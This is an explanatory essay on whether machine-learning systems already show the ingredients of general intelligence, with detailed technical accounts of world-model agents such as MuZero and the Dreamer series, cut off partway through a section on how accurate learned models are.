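# Do current machine-learning models already show the ingredients of general intelligence?

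## What the argument claims and what it needs to show

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or learn to do well, at a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have this ability, but even a strong chess program does not. Researchers call a machine that has it at roughly the human level or above an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they have long disagreed about what it would take to build one.

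Most AI systems now come out of machine learning. Instead of writing rules for each task, engineers write a general training procedure and let a program adjust itself to data. Some researchers argue that programs produced this way already acquire the parts of general intelligence, and that nothing fundamental remains to discover. The argument goes like this:

1. General intelligence needs certain ingredients. Among them are a world model (something inside a system from which one can predict what would follow from different actions), planning, concepts that match real causes, and the ability to learn how to learn.
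2. Neural networks trained by general-purpose methods acquire these ingredients from experience, without anyone building them in.
3. So what separates such networks from general intelligence is scale (larger networks, more data, more computing power) and the combination of the ingredients in one system. No unknown principle is missing.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, stated the argument's underlying assumption in his Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2019). He held that a few principles, compact enough to write down like the laws of physics, give rise to intelligence through learning, and that intelligence is more than "a huge bag of tricks". If he is right, ingredients that appear in a network unplanned are a sign of the general mechanism at work, but if intelligence is a bag of tricks, they are only some of those tricks.

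Someone can accept the first two steps without accepting the third. A yard can contain wheels, an engine and brakes without containing a car. To reach the conclusion, a proponent has to add that the list of ingredients is complete, or that any missing ones will develop in the same way. The proponent also has to claim that the ingredients will work together once they are in one system.

### What "general" means here

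The argument starts from a looser idea of intelligence than the existing formal definitions. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, told Filan that AGI is AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks. He admitted that this is imprecise. Memory and planning are among the components of general intelligence, but nobody can yet say which combinations of components count as general intelligence.

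Ngo described generality in terms of how many different environments a system can handle, how few demonstrations it needs to learn a new task, and whether it can act coherently over weeks and months. He thinks these are related. A system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but those aren't enough when it faces many environments, long tasks or little data, and it has to get "more out of less". This is why people look for things like world models, because a system that can predict the results of its actions has some chance of handling a case it never memorised.

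### How the networks learn

A neural network is a program made up of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons and arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The function might turn negative sums into zero and leave other sums unchanged. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Hidden layers then transform those numbers, and the last layer produces an answer, such as "dog" or "move left". What the network does depends on its weights, and a large network has billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are useless.

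Training improves the weights by gradient descent. Engineers choose a loss, a number *L* that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient of *L* gives, for every weight, the steepness with which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The computer then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers and η for the size of the step. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers, and the computer repeats the step a great many times. The formula contains no objects, causes or plans. If a trained network has any of these, either they helped to lower the loss or someone built them in.

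In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) learns from rewards, such as points in a game, instead of being given right answers. It observes a situation *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. A standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind built to play Atari video games. Its network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect in the long run after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The DQN is model-free, meaning it has no built-in part that predicts how its actions will affect the game. A model-based agent learns such a predictor and uses it to compare courses of action before choosing one, which is what planning means here.

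A latent variable is a number inside a network that summarises something about the input and is not given in the data. For example, a picture of a ball consists of thousands of pixel values, none of which is the ball's position. Suppose a network compresses the picture into a layer of ten numbers, and one of them increases steadily as the ball moves to the right. That number is a latent variable that tracks the ball's position.

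A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory *h* from each step to the next:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wh*ₜ₋₁ + *Ux*ₜ)

The weights *W* and *U* are normally fixed after training, while the memory keeps changing with every new input *x*. So a recurrent network can store what it learns slowly in the weights and quickly in the memory. Much of the case for learning to learn depends on this quick storage in the memory.

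### Where the list of ingredients comes from

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) gave a much-discussed list of ingredients. They distinguished pattern recognition, where learning means finding features that predict a label or a reward, from model building, where learning means working out how the world produces what one sees. They believed that people think mainly by building models, while the neural networks of the time mainly recognized patterns.

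Two of the proposed ingredients, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, appear in infancy. By about two months, babies expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. They also come to expect people and other agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. A child who watches someone dodge birds in a new video game can infer that the birds are dangerous without touching one.

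The other ingredients concern learning. Compositionality means building new ideas from familiar parts, as when someone sees an odd new vehicle as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. Learning to learn means that earlier tasks speed up later ones. Lake and colleagues call a model causal if its workings resemble, at an abstract level, the process that really produced the data. They placed variational auto-encoders (networks that compress images into latent variables and rebuild them) at the far end of the "causality spectrum" because a network can draw convincing handwritten digits by steps that look nothing like moving a pen. They also called planning with a model essential, since planning makes all this knowledge useful for action.

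"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite as its running example, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before freezing. The original DQN trained on about 924 hours of play. A later variant reached 83% of a professional gamer's score, but after two hours of training it still scored close to random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised for at most twenty minutes. Their best sessions scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, while the professional averaged 4,335. The human test was informal and had only two players, and the machine scores are a decade old.

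The point about flexibility has held up better than the scores. A person asked to get the lowest possible score in Frostbite, to beat a friend only narrowly, or to touch every ice floe exactly once can make a decent attempt straight away, because their model of the game stays the same and only the goal changes. A DQN's estimates of *Q* are specific to the goal it was trained on, so it needs new training for a new goal.

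One reviewer of an early draft objected that the comparison was unfair because the human brings years of experience and the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine needs a comparable starting point to learn as they do. They meant to stay neutral on whether the ingredients are innate, learned or both, and did not insist that programmers supply the starting point. They claimed only that the ingredients are important to human learning and that the machine learning of 2016 had mostly failed to capture them.

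### Learned or built in

That neutrality left room for a reply from nineteen researchers at DeepMind, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which accepted the list of ingredients and added autonomy to it. The researchers wanted agents that build their own internal models and work out how to use them, with as little hand-engineering as possible.

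Their main reason was practical. Physics and psychology have mature sciences, so a programmer can write down a model of them. It is unclear where an equivalent model would come from for human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even the video game Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water and polar bears.

Botvinick and colleagues also applied the complaint about experience to Bayesian Program Learning, a system built by Lake's group. It treats a handwritten character as a small program of pen strokes and can learn a new character from one example. It needed earlier training on only about 150 characters, while neural networks needed far more and still did worse. But a human designer with years of experience reading and writing had supplied the idea of strokes, and Botvinick and colleagues counted that experience as pretraining too.

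None of this rules out building assumptions into a network. Image networks, for example, assume that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, and the DeepMind group accepted generic assumptions of that kind. They also argued that a model is valuable if it supports good action, even if it isn't strictly true, just as Newtonian mechanics works for everyday purposes but not for particle physics. They noted that a model is useful only if something decides when and how to consult it, and an agent would have to learn that too.

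The reply is persuasive about the drawbacks of hand design. It does less to show that learning will succeed instead, and its authors conceded that extracting enough knowledge from limited data was still a key challenge. Responding to the commentaries in *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) reported that many commentators found the ingredients helpful and that the disagreement was about their origin and structure. Several commentators also thought the list was incomplete, and Lake's group agreed that the proposed additions would matter in the long run. This is a problem for the three-step argument, because a network could acquire everything on the 2016 list and still lack something.

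### Whether scale can do the rest

Lake and colleagues argued that evolution can alter the layout of a brain, while gradient descent only adjusts weights within a layout that someone has already chosen. Building the right representations from scratch that way, they wrote, "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". Researchers do keep inventing better layouts, but then they are doing the search themselves.

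The fullest statement of the opposite view is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen prompted by GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen's explanation is that networks learn whatever most easily lowers the loss. Early in training, that is memorisation. But a table of every sum on the internet would be enormous, and past a certain point a procedure for arithmetic is the most compact way to predict the answers. By the same reasoning, the most compact solution to thousands of varied tasks is a general procedure for picking up tasks. This is a conjecture about why scale works, and Branwen describes the underlying questions as heavily debated.

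Ngo leaned the same way in his conversation with Filan. Neural networks had been improving for about seventy years, with more and more computing power and relatively few big algorithmic changes, so he saw no strong reason to expect that AGI needs a paradigm shift. He was much less sure how much structure engineers would have to design. Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through possible sequences of moves, seemed to him very hard for a network to learn on its own.

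Sceptics think current models lack a particular ingredient. Ngo's earlier essay, *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (2018), summarised the views of several sceptics, including Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. Pearl distinguishes between noticing that two things go together, knowing what would happen if one changed something, and knowing what would have happened had things gone differently. He places deep learning at the first level. In the comments on the essay, one reader answered that a game-playing agent may end up with something that works like a causal model, because that is the simplest way to win. Another replied that such agents learn about causes only because they can run endless experiments in toy worlds.

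Rich Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, is a more recent dissenter. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and wants agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Yet he also thinks that one of the main obstacles, the way networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, is "totally curable" with ideas he and his colleagues already have. Someone who claims that no principle is missing needs to say whether such a cure would count as a new principle or as engineering. Otherwise, any later advance can be described in hindsight as scale and combination. Branwen wrote in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that one can largely regard intelligence as solved, then listed many things this view doesn't explain, starting with why networks need so much more data than people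 do.

### Why it matters for AI risk

If the argument holds, methods already in use may produce dangerous capabilities given enough computing power, without a scientific breakthrough beforehand to serve as a warning. Developers could also build such systems without understanding them, because gradient descent works even when no one knows what the weights represent. To convey the stakes, Ngo asked Filan to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking a thousand times faster. Ngo expected a noticeable run-up to AGI, but thought it might be too short for governments to react in time.

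More hopefully, if the argument holds, safety researchers would already have the right kind of system to study, and what they learn about controlling trained networks should carry over. If it fails, that work may carry over badly. How well it carries over also depends on the mix of ingredients. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects the alignment problems of a future brain-like AGI to have more in common with those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, than with those of language models. The same uncertainty applies above the human level. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists scaling and "technological paradigm shifts" as separate pathways from AGI to superintelligence.

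### Three questions for the evidence

Good performance is not enough to show that a model has an ingredient of general intelligence, because a system can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Researchers therefore train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as an object's position, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may never use it. In the better studies, researchers also change the activity and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

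Whether an ingredient was learned or designed in is usually a matter of degree, and we have to judge each part of a system separately. An agent may learn its model of a game from experience and then plan with a search procedure that its programmers wrote. Such an agent is good evidence that networks can learn world models, but not that they can learn to plan.

The argument needs to show that a system can use an ingredient in situations unlike its training. Lake and colleagues proposed a test for a network that predicts how balls bounce in a box. If it has learned something like Newtonian mechanics, it should also work with more balls, other shapes and a tilted box. They judged that PhysNet, a Facebook network that predicted whether towers of blocks would fall, generalised only to a limited extent. It managed four-block towers after training on towers of two and three, but it needed at least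 100,000 scenes to learn that one judgement. Researchers disagree about how far a fair test should depart from the training. Botvinick and colleagues held that a model need only suit the range of tasks an agent is likely to meet. By that standard, a network could fail on the tilted box and still have a good world model. But general intelligence by definition covers a very wide range of tasks, so such failures matter more.

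## Agents that learn a model of their world and plan with it

World models and planning are easiest to study in agents that engineers built to use them. A model-based agent includes a network trained to predict the results of actions, so researchers don't need probes to find a world model. They still don't know how much such a network can learn from experience alone, or how much of the rest of the agent people still have to write.

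### States, rewards and the model-based loop

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step *t* the environment is in some state *s*ₜ, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward *r*ₜ. Often the agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, which leaves out part of the state. For example, a single first-person view of a maze shows very little of the layout (Hamrick, 2019, *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*). The agent's policy π is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into an action.

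Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the environment as two probability distributions, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*o*ₜ ~ *p*(· | *s*ₜ)

A world model is a learned approximation of these distributions, or of some useful part of them. It can leave out details, just as a weather model doesn't track every molecule of air.

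The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.997, a common setting for video games, a reward 333 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A model-based agent then runs in a loop:

1. It acts in the environment with its current policy.
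2. It stores the observations, actions and rewards in a memory, the replay buffer.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the model until its predictions match the stored experience.
4. The agent uses the model to plan its next action or to practise.
5. It acts again, and reaches situations that its earlier, clumsier policy never reached, which gives the model something new to learn from.

An agent can carry out step 4 in two ways. In decision-time planning, it runs the model forward before each move and compares the outcomes. In background planning, it runs the model forward only during training, to improve a policy that later acts without looking ahead. These terms are standard, and Hamrick's review uses them to classify the whole field.

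Here is a small example of the arithmetic. An agent can take a reward of 1 now, after which nothing more happens. Or it can take 0 now and move to a state where, according to its model, it will receive a reward of 3 on the next step with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth

0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0) = 2.16

so the planner waits. The prediction need not be exact for this to be the right choice, since waiting pays as long as the true probability is above about 0.37. If the true figure is 0.3, waiting is worth only 0.81 and the planner makes a mistake because of its model.

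A model-free agent can arrive at the same two numbers by trying both options many times, but it adapts more slowly when something changes. If the later reward drops from 3 to 1 and the planner's model includes that change, the planner recalculates that option's value as 0.72 and takes the immediate reward on its next choice. The model-free agent has to receive the smaller reward repeatedly before its estimates come down.

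Richard Sutton's Dyna combined real experience with experience generated by a learned model as early as 1991. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's "World Models" applied this idea to neural networks and raw images. One network compressed each frame of a game into a few latent variables, a recurrent network predicted how those variables would change, and a small controller could learn to act in the environment simulated by these predictions. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) cites that work for "dreaming", the field's term for this kind of practice.

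### MuZero and tree search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known example of decision-time planning with a learned model. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but its programmers had given it a perfect simulator of each game. MuZero replaces the simulator with three jointly trained networks.

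The representation network *h* turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation:

*s*₀ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

The dynamics network *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the expected reward and the next hidden state:

*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

The prediction network *f* takes any hidden state and outputs a probability for each action (a first guess at what to play) and a value, the return to expect from there:

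*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ = *f*(*s*ₖ)

Here *k* counts imagined steps, so MuZero can apply *g* repeatedly to follow a line of play that never happens in the game.

To choose a move, it builds a tree of such lines by Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is *s*₀ and every branch is an action. One simulation goes down the tree from the root, and at each node it follows the action with the highest score:

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

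*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. *P* is the prediction network's initial estimate for the action, *N* is the number of visits to the node, and *n* is the number of times the search has tried this action. The factor *c* starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. Suppose a node has had 100 visits. An untried action with *P* = 0.1 gets a bonus of 1.25, so the search will probably try it. After nine tries the bonus is down to 0.125, and whether the search tries the action again depends mainly on *Q*.

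When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, MuZero calls the dynamics network once and the prediction network once, and adds a new node. It then works out the return along the path it took, using the predicted value for everything beyond the last step:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ + γⁿ*v*ₙ

After each simulation, MuZero updates the averages along the path back to the root of its search tree. It ran 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Actions that do well in the simulations collect the most visits, and the agent picks its real move at random, with probabilities proportional to the visits.

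Training starts from a recorded moment in an earlier game. The representation network reads the real observations, and the dynamics network runs forward for five steps using the actions that the agent really took. At each step the loss compares three predictions with what the record shows:

*L* = Σₖ [ ℓ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + ℓ(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + ℓ(πₖ, *p*ₖ) ] + *c*‖θ‖²

The target for the reward is the reward *u* that the game gave. The target for the value, *z*, is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The target for the action probabilities, π, is the share of visits that each action received in the search. The last term, with constant *c*, only keeps the weights small. The agent improves by training towards π, because search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training moves that guess closer to the search's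 result, so the next search starts from a better guess.

MuZero's loss does not require the hidden state to resemble a board or a screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the agent is free to invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. MuZero has a world model in the sense used here, because it can predict what would follow from different actions, but its predictions are about reward, value and its own likely choices. There is no reason to expect the hidden state to hold the information needed for a new goal, such as touching every ice floe in Frostbite exactly once, since keeping track of visited floes never lowered the loss.

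MuZero also received a little information about the rules, because the environment lists the legal moves for the current board position. AlphaZero used the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves throughout its search tree and recognise the end of the game. MuZero has learned substitutes for all of these. It gets no list of legal moves inside the tree, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur.

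### What MuZero achieved, and what the planning contributed

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, scoring random play as 0% and a human tester as 100%. Its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. On Frostbite, where the original DQN did very poorly, MuZero averaged 631,379 points, more than a hundred times the human tester's score.

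MuZero needed 20 billion frames of experience per game to reach these scores, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The scores are therefore little evidence of the human ability to pick up a game in minutes. A variant that reuses old games more heavily reached a median of 731% on 200 million frames, about as many as the original DQN used. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games where points are rare.

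The follow-up experiments are more informative about planning than the headline scores. In Go, the team gave the trained agent up to ten seconds to search per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. The agent kept getting stronger with more time, and gained as much from it as AlphaZero did using the true rules. This is good evidence that the learned model remains useful well beyond the five steps it trained on. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well even when it followed the network's first guess with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari, and also that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could add.

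Search still mattered during training. When the team trained the same network on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with a model-free method, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. So in Atari, planning seems to have helped mainly by improving what the network learned. It is less clear how much a finished agent needs it.

### DreamerV3 and practice in imagination

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) describes DreamerV3, an agent that uses its model to imagine future sequences only during training. When it acts, it follows its policy without searching, though the model still summarises the current situation for the policy at every step.

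The model is a recurrent state-space model, which splits the agent's picture of the situation into a memory *h* and a latent variable *z*:

- Memory: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: *z*ₜ ~ *q*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: *ẑ*ₜ ~ *p*(*ẑ*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

The encoder produces *z* from the memory *h* and the current image *x*. The dynamics predictor produces *ẑ*, a prediction of *z* made from the memory alone, before the image arrives. Once these predictions are good, the agent can continue without images by feeding *ẑ* back into the memory in place of *z*, choosing another action, and repeating the process. Because *z* is drawn at random, the same start can lead to different imagined futures, whereas MuZero's dynamics network gives one fixed outcome for each action. Other small networks use *h* and *z* to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

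The loss for the model has three parts:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *L*(dynamics) + 0.1 × *L*(representation)

The prediction loss is low when the model gives high probability to the true image, reward and continuation. The other two parts both compare the encoder's output with the dynamics predictor's prediction of it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The dynamics loss updates only the predictor, to bring its predictions closer to the encoder's output, while the representation loss updates only the encoder, ten times more weakly, to make its output easier to predict.

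That second pull could empty *z* of information, because a *z* that carried none would be perfectly predictable. The prediction loss works against this, since an empty *z* doesn't help rebuild an image. Training also switches off the two gap losses whenever the gap falls below a small threshold (about 1.44 bits).

The policy comes from two more networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. Training takes a remembered situation, and the actor and the model together produce an imagined sequence of about fifteen steps. In Minecraft, where the agent acts twenty times a second, this is less than one second of play. Everything further off has to come from the critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for joining the imagined rewards to the critic's estimates *v*:

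*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ₊₁ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁]

Each target would use one predicted reward and the critic's estimate of the next state's value if λ were 0, and all the predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate for the final state if λ were 1. Dreamer sets λ to 0.95. The critic learns to predict *R*, while the actor makes an action more likely if *R* is above the critic's estimate and less likely if it is below. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

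This resembles planning only during training, when the agent compares the predicted results of different courses of action; it makes no such comparisons while acting. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the method as moving the work of planning into the training phase. This makes the agent's behaviour quick and well practised, but the agent would have to practise again for a new goal, although it could do much of that practice in its existing model.

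### One configuration for 150 tasks

Reinforcement learning has a reputation for being fiddly. Moving an algorithm from video games to robots usually means weeks of adjusting its settings, partly because one task pays rewards in hundredths and another in hundreds of thousands. Much of the work in DreamerV3 went into removing that problem. For example, it predicts large quantities on a compressed scale:

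symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) · ln(|*x*| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 100,000 becomes 11.5, so the same learning rate can cope with both.

Hafner and colleagues ran the algorithm on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft. It matched or beat specialised methods in most groups. In the mazes, it did better than strong model-free agents that had ten times as much experience. EfficientZero, a more complicated system, still scored highest on a test that allows only two hours of play per Atari game. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, called the problem "notoriously hard" and the results "fantastic" (Scientific American, 2025).

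The "one configuration" was not quite the same for every task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists a network of 12 million weights for the robot tasks and one of 200 million for the others. The amount of training per step of experience also varies between groups of tasks. These choices follow the computing budget, and the settings that usually need careful tuning stayed the same.

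The team blocked different learning signals and found that Dreamer depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on reward, so most of its competence came from modelling the world rather than from the particular task. Across six sizes from 12 million to 400 million weights, larger networks scored higher and needed less experience. Someone who expects further scaling to lead to general intelligence would predict this result, though the range is narrow and the team measured it on only two tasks.

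### Diamonds in Minecraft

Each Minecraft game starts in a new, randomly generated landscape. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, build a table and a wooden pickaxe, use that to dig stone for a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about twenty minutes. Earlier systems had collected diamonds only with the help of recordings of human play or a hand-made series of easier tasks.

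DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. In all ten training runs, it found at least one within 100 million steps. Each run took about nine days on a single graphics processor. Three well-known model-free algorithms found no diamonds under the same conditions, though some got as far as the iron pickaxe.

In the 2023 version of the paper, the agent found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. It also had help from the environment, which gave a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, so the agent did not have to discover for itself that a furnace is useful. It could craft an item with a single command, where a human player has to move items around with the mouse, and blocks broke much faster than normal. In the real game, breaking a block of wood can mean holding a button for 400 steps, and an untrained agent choosing at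 random among 25 actions would do that about once in 10⁵⁶⁰ attempts. Hafner and colleagues argue, reasonably, that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting. The twelve rewards were more significant help, because breaking a distant goal into useful intermediate ones is a large part of what people mean by planning.

### Learning from recordings alone

For a robot, 100 million steps of trial and error would be slow and dangerous. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained their agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play instead. The agent doesn't interact with the game until the final test.

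Its model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 2 billion weights. In the first of three training phases, the model learns to predict the video, given the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Next, it learns to imitate the players on twenty tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a task has succeeded. In the last phase, the policy practises inside the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from how the humans played.

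Dreamer 4 played a harder version of Minecraft than DreamerV3 did, with ordinary screen images and crafting by mouse. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The pickaxe is the better measure because seven diamonds is a small number. Trained by imitation alone, the same network made the pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes and found no diamonds. An agent that the team built from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11.2%. Practice in imagination accounts for the gain from 16.9% to 29%, since the last phase of training used no new data.

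An experiment with missing action labels is perhaps more relevant to generality. The team trained the model on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of image accuracy, the model kept 85% and 100% of the benefit of full labels. The team then provided labels only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans, and tested the model in two other regions, one full of lava and red rock, the other of yellow blocks and black towers. The model had trained on video of these regions, but without action labels. It still kept 76% and 80% of the benefit. So it had learned something about the effects of actions that carried over to places that look quite different, although the controls and basic mechanics stay the same.

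During the test, however, the team gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of 25 tasks in order, from "mine logs" (ten times) through the table and the three pickaxes to "mine diamond". The agent had the skill to carry out each task in an unfamiliar landscape, but it did not choose the tasks or their order. Hafner and colleagues list the automatic discovery of such intermediate goals as future work, along with longer memory, since the model can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds.

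### World-model agents in 2026

Much of the work since then applies the same idea to robots, where the models predict camera images. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes PlayWorld (2026), which learns its model from a robot's undirected play. Reinforcement learning inside that model improved the robot's performance in the real world, which is a stricter test than a game because no programmer wrote the real world's rules. The survey also covers World-Gymnast, where training inside a video model worked better than training by imitation or in conventional simulation software.

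World-VLA-Loop keeps updating its world model with the policy's new behaviour as the policy improves. An improving policy reaches situations that are missing from the model's data, and a fixed model fails most often in these situations, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Video models of this type also need a lot of computation because they build each frame in many small steps. Horizon Imagination processes several future frames in parallel, which makes longer imagined sequences practical.

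Other researchers are refining Dreamer itself. Standard Dreamer follows one imagined future from each starting point, while Wong's version explores several at once and keeps mutually exclusive ones separate. It made a modest gain on one task, a small game of tag, where it scored 4.5% higher than the original and varied less between episodes. None of these systems covers as wide a range of tasks as DreamerV3, which handles 150, and they are better seen as extensions of the method than as a new kind of agent.

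### What the networks learned and what people wrote

World models are good evidence for the second step of the argument for general intelligence. Nobody told MuZero how a knight moves or Dreamer what happens when a pickaxe hits stone, and in Go, planning with MuZero's learned model worked as well as planning with the real rules. But *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that a learned model's errors can build up along an imagined sequence and bias the agent's decisions.

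People designed the planning methods that MuZero and Dreamer use. They wrote MuZero's search, including the formula for choosing which branch to explore, and decided that Dreamer should practise in fifteen-step sequences. Since neither system had to learn tree search, these results don't test Ngo's guess that it would be very hard for a network to learn on its own. Evidence on that has to come from agents with no built-in planner.

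A proponent could reply that MuZero's search takes only a handful of equations, which work for both Go and Ms. Pac-Man. If intelligence rests on a few compact principles, as Bengio proposed, it shouldn't matter much whether gradient descent finds one of them or a programmer writes it. This seems right about whether such systems can be built. But the reply weakens the claim that the ingredients arise unplanned, and it doesn't cover the twelve milestones or the list of 25 tasks, which apply only to Minecraft.

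These methods work on many tasks, but they usually train a separate agent for each one. MuZero trained new networks for each of its 57 Atari games, so the agent that plays Frostbite can't play Pong. DreamerV3 also started from scratch on each of its 150 tasks. Dreamer 4 handles twenty tasks with one network, but they all take place in Minecraft. Zhu argues that a generalist agent should build up reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the effects of actions, and adapt it to each new environment. The person in Lake's Frostbite example starts with this kind of knowledge, which is why two minutes of watching was enough. Hafner and colleagues listed a single world model across many domains as a direction for future research in 2023 and again in 2025.

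## How accurate the learned models are, and whether general agents must have one

An agent can win games with a model that is accurate only in the situations it usually meets. General intelligence requires a model that is accurate in more situations, because an agent with a new goal has to consider actions it has rarely taken. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups tested how well game-playing agents cope outside their usual situations, and the results were mostly discouraging. More recently, theorists have tried to prove that every general agent needs a world model.

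### How errors compound

A planner looks several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model, so a mistake at one step spoils the steps after it. Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and never cancel out. The chance that a ten-step prediction is right all the way through is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and for fifty steps it is about 0.08. To get ten steps right 95% of the time, the model would have to be right 99.5% of the time at each step.

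In practice, many of a learned model's errors don't change the agent's decision, and an agent like MuZero plans again from a fresh observation after every real move. But a model that predicts one step ahead very accurately can still be nearly useless for a long plan.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

MuZero learns to predict rewards and values instead of images, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls such a model "value-equivalent". In the strict sense, a value-equivalent model gives the right value for every policy in some set, including policies the agent has never followed. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model does this. They trained 80 agents on the games Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout (bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks). They then compared the reward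 the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the same sequence earned in the real game.

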